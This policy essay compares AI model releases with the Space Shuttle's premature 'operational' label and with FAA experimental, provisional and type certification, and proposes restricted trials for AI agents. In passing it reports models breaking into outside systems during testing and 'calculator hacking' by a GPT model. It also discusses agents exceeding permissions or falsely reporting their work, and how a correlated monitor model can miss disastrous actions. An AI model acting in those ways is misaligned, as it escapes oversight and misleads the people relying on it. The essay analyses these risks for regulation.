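OpenAI argues that releasing models before anyone fully understands them is part of making them safe, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the company's reasoning. If powerful AI were going to arrive in one sudden jump, developers would have to treat every earlier system with extreme caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld its GPT-2 model. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and on that view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in real use. Deployment also gives society time to adapt.

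Its July 2026 version is more cautious. OpenAI still says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and now adds that developers must combine testing with limited access, close monitoring and the ability to pause. As an example, it describes an internal model in which employees found faults that the tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those faults, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI says that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use.

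This is a strong argument, and the Shuttle's history supports part of it. NASA learned only by flying STS-3 that Columbia's cargo bay doors could jam in the cold.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the earlier version subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). NASA's engineers faced a similar burden of proof over Columbia. OpenAI has since moved some way towards Brundage's position. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and outside release) and requires a safety review before a model advances. OpenAI also wants written safety cases, but it admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

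OpenAI's best example also shows only the value of a small, monitored trial, because the faults appeared during limited use by its own staff. It isn't evidence that selling a model to millions of people makes it safer. Learning from use also requires someone to act on what they learn, and NASA kept flying the Shuttle despite receiving new evidence about its O-rings on flight after flight.

If developers need real use to find out how a model behaves, then every use is partly a test, and the product is developmental by the definition that applies to the Shuttle. OpenAI can use this reasoning to defend releasing the product, but it also makes the product hard to sell as finished.

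### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different defence in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products from it and organizations have to change how they work, which is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes.

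On this view, customers do much of the testing that a developer leaves undone. Even if the developer says a model is ready, a hospital or an airline will want to see it work reliably on less important tasks before trusting it with important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market rewards caution too. Waymo, which was careful with its self-driving cars, succeeded, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They would also put the main defences against misuse outside the model, for instance in e-mail filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

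A premature label may matter much less for AI than it did for the Shuttle. The White House ordered government agencies to move their satellites to the Shuttle, so they could not wait for evidence that it was reliable. Most of today's AI customers can wait for that evidence before they adopt a product.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument works best for accidents in organizations that adopt AI slowly. It works less well for attackers, who don't need to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. They acknowledge this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal because its risks can surprise even its developers, and that governments may therefore need to stop companies from selling some models. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that freely available models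 are only months behind the best ones, so a ban would gain little time. They would rather spend money on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids.

The break-ins of 2026 are a harder problem for the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor expected most of the risk to come from using AI rather than developing it, but the models involved got into outside systems while their developers were still testing them. A hospital's decision to delay buying a model cannot prevent an accident in the developer's laboratory.

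Another critique, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, welcomes "normal technology" as a catchphrase but expects people to misinterpret it. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" for technologies that transformed society, and they want plenty of regulation. But someone who knows only the phrase could easily conclude that AI needs no special care, much as people who heard "operational" in 1982 could conclude that the Shuttle was safe.

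### Software that never stops changing

NASA could point to a day when it considered the test flights over, but AI companies keep changing their products after launch. They increasingly update models without fully retraining them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one GPT-5 model was in service than between that model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions.

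Software can change constantly without being experimental. Banks can rely on systems they update all the time because engineers usually know which parts a change will affect and can test those parts again. This is harder with a model, because training it to do one thing better may make it worse at something else. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back, gave up less easily than earlier ones.

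"Operational or developmental" is therefore too crude a distinction for such a product. If every frontier model is developmental for as long as it is sold, the word is of little use to customers, just as it was of little use when the Columbia board applied it to all human spaceflight. OpenAI's three stages are an improvement, but they mainly describe who can use a model. Even in the last stage, a model's behavior may be well understood when it translates text but poorly understood when it acts as an agent with access to a company's accounts.

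Customers would learn more from a failure rate for a particular version, job and set of tools. The company would have to measure it again after each important change. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish forecasts of these rates in system cards before release and report afterwards how accurate they were. Under that rule, OpenAI would have told customers to expect calculator hacking in about 2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and would later have had to report that the true number was 35.

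## Experimental and certified status in aviation as a model for AI releases

When Reagan called the Shuttle operational, no rule specified what evidence that label required. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets people fly an unproven aircraft but limits where they fly, for what purpose and with whom aboard. To have those limits lifted, the maker must produce the kind of evidence the FAA specified beforehand. A regulator could similarly allow AI models to be released under restrictions, then lift the restrictions for one use at a time as developers produce the required evidence.

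### What an experimental certificate allows

A type certificate is the FAA's finding that an aircraft design meets the standards for its class. An experimental certificate lets someone fly an aircraft without a type certificate. The owner must state a purpose, and the acceptable ones, listed in eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*, do not include ordinary passenger transport. They include research, flights to show that a design meets the rules, crew training, air shows, racing, market surveys, and flying a plane that amateurs built for their own education or recreation.

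*Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates*, published by the flight school Angle of Attack, reproduces the main restrictions on experimental aircraft. A pilot must stay inside an FAA-assigned area until someone has shown that the aircraft is controllable at all its normal speeds and has no hazardous characteristics. Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, the pilot must fly by day, under the rules for clear weather, and away from densely populated areas. The pilot must also tell everyone aboard that the aircraft is experimental. A separate rule in the eCFR, *Flight test areas*, confines test flights to open water or sparsely populated land with little air traffic.

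Experimental aircraft can be used for some paid work, although people often describe them as closed to it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) barred owners from carrying people or property for hire, but FAA lawyers interpreted that wording to allow payment for other uses that kept to the aircraft's stated purpose. The current restriction is narrower and bars paid carriage mainly in operations that need an airline's or commercial operator's certificate.

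The FAA loosened other limits in a July 2025 rule, whose second stage took effect on 24 July 2026. According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*, the agency can now let certain experimental aircraft fly over densely populated areas in every phase of flight. Before, it could allow this only for takeoffs and landings. Companies can also carry people or cargo for pay on "space support" flights without an airline's certificate. ASA's *2026 FAR-FC Update* (2025) defines these as flights through the air by a launch vehicle, or part of one, that are not themselves launches or re-entries. A research certificate now lasts three years unless the FAA sets a shorter period, according to CustomsMobile.

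### From experimental to certified

To earn a type certificate, a maker tests the design against written standards for its structure, engines, controls and other systems. Near the end, crews make "function and reliability" flights, using the aircraft much as its customers will. ARSA (2025), an association of aircraft repair stations, reproduces the rule for these flights in its training material. They must total at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before, and at least 150 hours otherwise. They should give "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft is reliable and works properly.

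The requirement began in 1947 as a "service test", according to the FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-powered Airplanes*. Under European guidance, which Sofema Aviation Services (2023) quotes, crews should fly a continuous schedule in an aircraft very close to the final design, and in a representative range of weather and airfields.

Flying 300 hours without a serious failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such failures happen less than about once in 100 hours, by the arithmetic used earlier for the Shuttle. For airliners, the FAA requires any failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for a thousand years without such a failure to demonstrate that rate.

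Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Airliners had once averaged roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators required new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

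Engineers meet the standard mostly by design and analysis. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, so they provide backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in every thousand has a cause that disables both, the pair fails once in 100 million hours, ten times more often than the standard allows. The first calculation holds only if the backup is independent, and the second O-ring in the Shuttle's boosters was not independent of the first.

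Aviation also has a provisional status between experimental and certified. Under eCFR's *Provisionally certificated civil aircraft*, a maker can use an aircraft with this status to train crews, show it to buyers and test it in service. If the maker or the FAA decides that safety requires a change, the aircraft may not be flown until the change has been made and approved.

Testing and reporting continue after certification. According to eCFR, after a material change to a design, an airline must fly at least 50 hours of proving tests, without ordinary passengers, for each kind of operation it plans. Manufacturers must report listed kinds of failure to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them. If the agency finds an unsafe condition that may exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which lists the inspections or repairs owners must make. The FAA issues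 these orders routinely. ARSA (2026) lists one for Gulfstream aircraft that was published on 2 July 2026 and took effect 15 days later.

### Paying passengers on an uncertified rocket

Under a third arrangement, private spaceflight companies can sell seats on a vehicle that nobody has certified as safe, as long as the passengers know this. Congress established the principle in 2004, and eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* contains the details.

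Before taking any money, a company must tell each passenger in writing that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. It must list every known hazard that could cause death or serious injury, and say that there are unknown hazards too. It must also tell the passenger how many people have flown in space and how many have died, and how often this vehicle has flown and had serious mishaps. This must all be clear to someone without special education. The passenger can then ask questions, and must sign a consent form that names the vehicle.

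Before carrying a passenger, the company must obtain the passenger's consent and verify in flight that the vehicle's hardware and software work together. People on the ground, who have not consented to the risk, get much stronger protection because the FAA can refuse a launch that endangers them.

Congress has barred the FAA, with few exceptions, from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, so that companies can gain experience before the government settles on rules. This "learning period" has lasted much longer than planned. GAO gave its expiry date as March 2024, but Congress extended it again, and the date is now 1 January 2028, according to FAA's *Human Space Flight*. The Congressional Research Service reports that in September 2023 the FAA told Congress it thought both the agency and the industry were ready for a new safety framework.

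Both sides can cite the safety record. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* found that no passenger had died on a commercial flight by May 2025. In 2014, before Virgin Galactic carried paying passengers, one crew member died and another was injured on a test flight of its SpaceShipTwo.

Companies still testing a reusable suborbital vehicle can apply for an experimental permit instead. eCFR's *Experimental Permits* sets tighter conditions, including a ban on carrying people or property for hire. The company must keep the vehicle's possible impact point inside an approved area away from densely populated places. It must also record every anomaly in a safety-critical system, find all its root causes, and make every correction before the next flight.

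### Where the Shuttle would have fitted

None of these rules bound NASA, which flew the Shuttle as a government vehicle, and some of them did not exist in 1985. Applying them to the Shuttle as it was that year still shows what NASA's label allowed:

| Status | Could the Shuttle fly? | Could it carry customers' satellites for a fee? | Could Christa McAuliffe fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental certificate | Yes, for research and testing | No, under the older flat ban | Perhaps, if she did not pay and knew that it was experimental |
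| Provisional certificate | Yes, once NASA had made any change it judged necessary for safety | No, without special permission | Only with special authorization |
| Type certificate | No | No | No |
| Commercial spaceflight licence | Yes, if it did not endanger the public | Yes | Yes, with written consent |

The Shuttle could not have earned a type certificate under the airliner standard, because many single failures could destroy it. Its four test flights totaled 470 hours, however, which would have met the minimum flying time.

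The Shuttle would have fit the commercial spaceflight rules much better. NASA could have carried the satellites and the teacher, Christa McAuliffe, but it would have had to give her a written list of known hazards, including the damaged booster seals.

The rules for experimental permits would have changed more at NASA. They cover only suborbital vehicles, but their rule on anomalies would have required NASA to stop flying after the second mission, in November 1981, until it had found out why gas was eroding an O-ring and corrected the cause. The permit rules also limit safety staff to 60 hours of work in the week before a flight, which some contractors at Kennedy exceeded.

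### A new agent under experimental terms

Suppose a developer has built an agent that repairs faults in business software. The agent can read a company's code, write changes and install them. The developer's own tests look good, and it wants to start selling the agent. Under a scheme modelled on aviation, it could release the agent as follows.

At first, 200 companies may use the agent. Each has staff who can check the agent's work, and each gives it a copy of the company's software that is isolated from the live system. The agent cannot send messages outside the company, spend money or create accounts. Like a flight test area, these limits protect outsiders, who haven't agreed to the test. The developer has to enforce them with controls that the agent can't change, not just instruct the agent to obey them. Existing "preview" and "trusted access" releases restrict who may use a model, but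 this scheme would also restrict what the model can access.

Each customer gets a short notice that no public body has certified the agent. The notice lists the agent's known faults, with a measured rate for each, and warns that there are probably others. It also states how many tasks the agent has attempted, how many serious incidents there have been, and what the developer did about them. Someone with authority over the affected systems has to sign the notice.

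Customers report every case in which the agent exceeds its permissions, destroys data or gives a false account of its work, even if nobody is harmed. The developer passes serious cases to a regulator within 72 hours and switches off the function involved until it has tested a fix. The aviation rule needs adapting here because engineers can usually find out why a valve stuck, but often nobody can say why a model did something. The developer might have to block the behaviour from outside the model, by removing a permission, and then show that the block works.

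The developer and the regulator agree on a pass mark before the trial begins. In this example, the mark is fewer than one serious unauthorized action in 100,000 tasks, with 95 per cent confidence. To meet it, the agent must complete about 300,000 tasks without a serious unauthorized action. If each of the 200 companies gives the agent 100 tasks a day, the trial takes 15 days. If one such action occurs, the trial needs about 474,000 tasks in total. If the developer changes the agent in response, some of the earlier evidence no longer counts.

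The number of tasks a clean record must cover depends on the share of serious failures that reviewers notice. If they notice 80 per cent, the record must cover 375,000 tasks. The developer should therefore plant some known faults among the tasks to measure that share.

Passing would lift some of the restrictions for one version of the agent doing one job with one set of tools. More companies could use it, and it could install small changes in live systems. It would still need separate approval before deleting records or moving money, because at 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would allow up to 100 serious failures daily.

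For irreversible actions, the developer would have to adopt aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a second system or a person would approve each action. If the agent attempts something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks and an independent monitor misses one attempt in 1,000, a disaster gets through once in 100 million tasks. But if the monitor is a similar model, and whatever misleads the agent also misleads the monitor half the time, a disaster gets through once in 200,000 tasks.

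### What AI law already requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving AI an experimental status. It exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and it exempts testing before a product goes on the market unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. Real-world tests of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, require an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. A test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

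The act also provides for "sandboxes", in which a company develops a system under a regulator's supervision. The company can later use the record of that work to help show that its product complies, much as an aircraft maker uses its test flights. The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

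These testing rules apply to systems with a particular use. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the act, including evaluating their models, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents, but they don't need a certificate before release.

American state laws resemble aviation's reporting duties more than its certification requirements. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require the state to approve a model before customers get it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

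SB 315 in Illinois concerns audits. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan, which is useful because organizations don't always follow their rules. Marshall Space Flight Center, for example, did not always follow NASA's reporting rules. Judging whether the plan was good enough is harder and requires an outside standard.

Two California bills from 2025 address who should check AI systems. SB 813, as first proposed, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems and given developers who obtained a certificate some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. The bills complement each other because a developer that chooses and pays its own certifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one.

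The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also includes outside auditors. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to have one, along with internal controls and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press called this an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord also allows a company to release a model that has failed the company's own tests.

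Europe has restricted trials, New York will have incident reports, and the accord includes a promise of auditors. No government has yet combined these into an aviation-style scheme that would keep a frontier model under restrictions until it met a published standard for a particular job.

### Proposals for licences and certificates

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, registration with regulators, and possibly a licence to develop or release a frontier model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, preferred medicine to aviation as a model for regulation. Its *Safe Before Sale* (2023) recommended approval at several stages of development, as with new drugs, and put the burden of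 proof on the developer.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them, and that AI companies be required to buy the services of one. Private regulators might keep up with the technology better than a government agency could. SB 813 followed a similar plan but let developers choose whether to take part.

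Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, called licensing "neither feasible nor effective" in reply to the first wave of proposals. They argued that the cost of building a capable model would keep falling, so a regulator could not stop people who ignored the law, and that licences would concentrate power in the few companies able to obtain them. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, similarly warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict control of models would leave the technology in the hands of governments and large firms.

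The worry that certification would favour large firms is reasonable, because a trial with 200 corporate customers and thousands of hours of checking is easy for OpenAI and hard for a start-up. Aviation partly addresses this by setting different standards for different classes of aircraft, so an amateur can fly a home-built plane without meeting the standard for airliners. An AI scheme could similarly exempt models that have modest abilities or no access to anything important. Certifying a use also raises different problems from licensing the training of a model, because a company that fails to get a certificate for one use could still sell the model for others.

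### Nobody has written the standard

Aircraft engineers know what loads a wing must withstand, but nobody has agreed on equivalent requirements for an AI agent, so a regulator might have no standard to certify one against.

A general-purpose model cannot receive a type certificate today because nobody has defined a safe one, and nobody can list all its uses. The lack of a standard is a weaker objection to experimental certificates, which the FAA issues to aircraft that have not met one. Aviation's early standards were also less developed than today's, and the service test of 1947 required only reasonable assurance. A bank and a developer could agree on a pass mark for sorting letters long before anyone defines a safe model.

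Private spaceflight shows the danger of creating an experimental category without a certification standard. Congress meant the learning period to be temporary, but by 2028 it will have lasted more than 23 years. If AI never gets a standard, every model will stay experimental, and companies will treat a warning notice as their only duty. A regulator could reduce this danger by giving each experimental release an end date, after which the developer must show what it has learned or withdraw the product.

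### Who pays for the testing

A developer spends billions of dollars on a model and needs sales to pay for the next one. A ban on paid use during testing would hurt small companies most, and it might push developers to keep their best models to themselves, so that outsiders would learn even less about them.

The aviation rules don't require such a ban. Manufacturers can use experimental aircraft for market surveys and sales demonstrations, and commercial spaceflight companies charge their passengers. In the example above, the 200 companies could pay, but the developer could not sell the agent as a finished product or let a customer use it on members of the public who did not know about it.

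Delay would still be a drawback. Makers of electric air taxis have complained about how long certification takes, and Ripon Advance's *Moran’s bipartisan bill to help bolster FAA’s bandwidth passes Senate committee* (2026) describes a bill that would give the FAA expected but non-binding timelines for such aircraft. An AI model may be obsolete within months, so a regulator that took a year to decide would in effect ban it. A scheme for AI would need trials that finish in weeks.

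### When a certificate is wrong

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

MCAS read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development but did not fully revise its safety analysis. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and react within seconds, yet it left MCAS out of their manual. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees, and some FAA officials did not know how powerful the software had become.

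After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. The agency estimated that without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came four months later. NASA had similarly kept flying the Shuttle while it worked on the O-ring problem.

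A certificate can therefore give false confidence, and the risk may be greater with AI, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff would repeat the FAA's mistake. Regulators should also distrust any safety case that counts on a person to catch the model's errors, unless someone has tested how often people catch them.

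Certification was still useful after the MAX crashes. Regulators around the world had the power to ground the aircraft and did so within days of the second crash. It stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months while Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors. Investigators could also compare Boeing's decisions with written requirements, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation. When a frontier model causes harm, there is often no written requirement to compare the developer's decisions with, and usually no one outside the company can order the model withdrawn.

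### Updates and open weights

If every change to a model reopened certification, AI companies would either stop fixing faults or stop telling the regulator about changes.

The rules for experimental permits offer a way to avoid this problem. The FAA lists in each permit the kinds of design change a company may make without asking again. American regulators of medical devices similarly approve a plan for future changes to an AI product along with the product itself. An AI certificate could allow new filters and small corrections, but require a short repeat trial after retraining and a full one if the agent gained new tools.

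It is hard to decide which changes are small. Boeing got the 737 MAX approved as an amendment to a certificate from the 1960s, so much of the older aircraft's approval carried over, but the MCAS flight-control software made the MAX behave in a way its pilots did not expect. Nobody can tell from the size of a change to a language model how much its behaviour will shift, so the developer would have to measure the shift each time, on the tasks the certificate covers. The Columbia board wanted NASA to recertify the ageing Shuttle for a similar reason, because an old approval may no longer describe the machine in use.

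Models with published weights are a harder problem, because no regulator can recall them or stop people from removing their safeguards. The FAA can ground an amateur's aircraft because aircraft are visible and need somewhere to land.

A certification scheme could still require hospitals, banks and other organizations that use open models to use a certified version for certain jobs. It could also require developers to test a model in restricted use before publishing it. Neither measure would stop a criminal from misusing a model, or a developer in a country without the scheme from publishing an untested one. Certification would mostly protect people from careless use by organizations that obey the law, so governments would need other defences against deliberate misuse.
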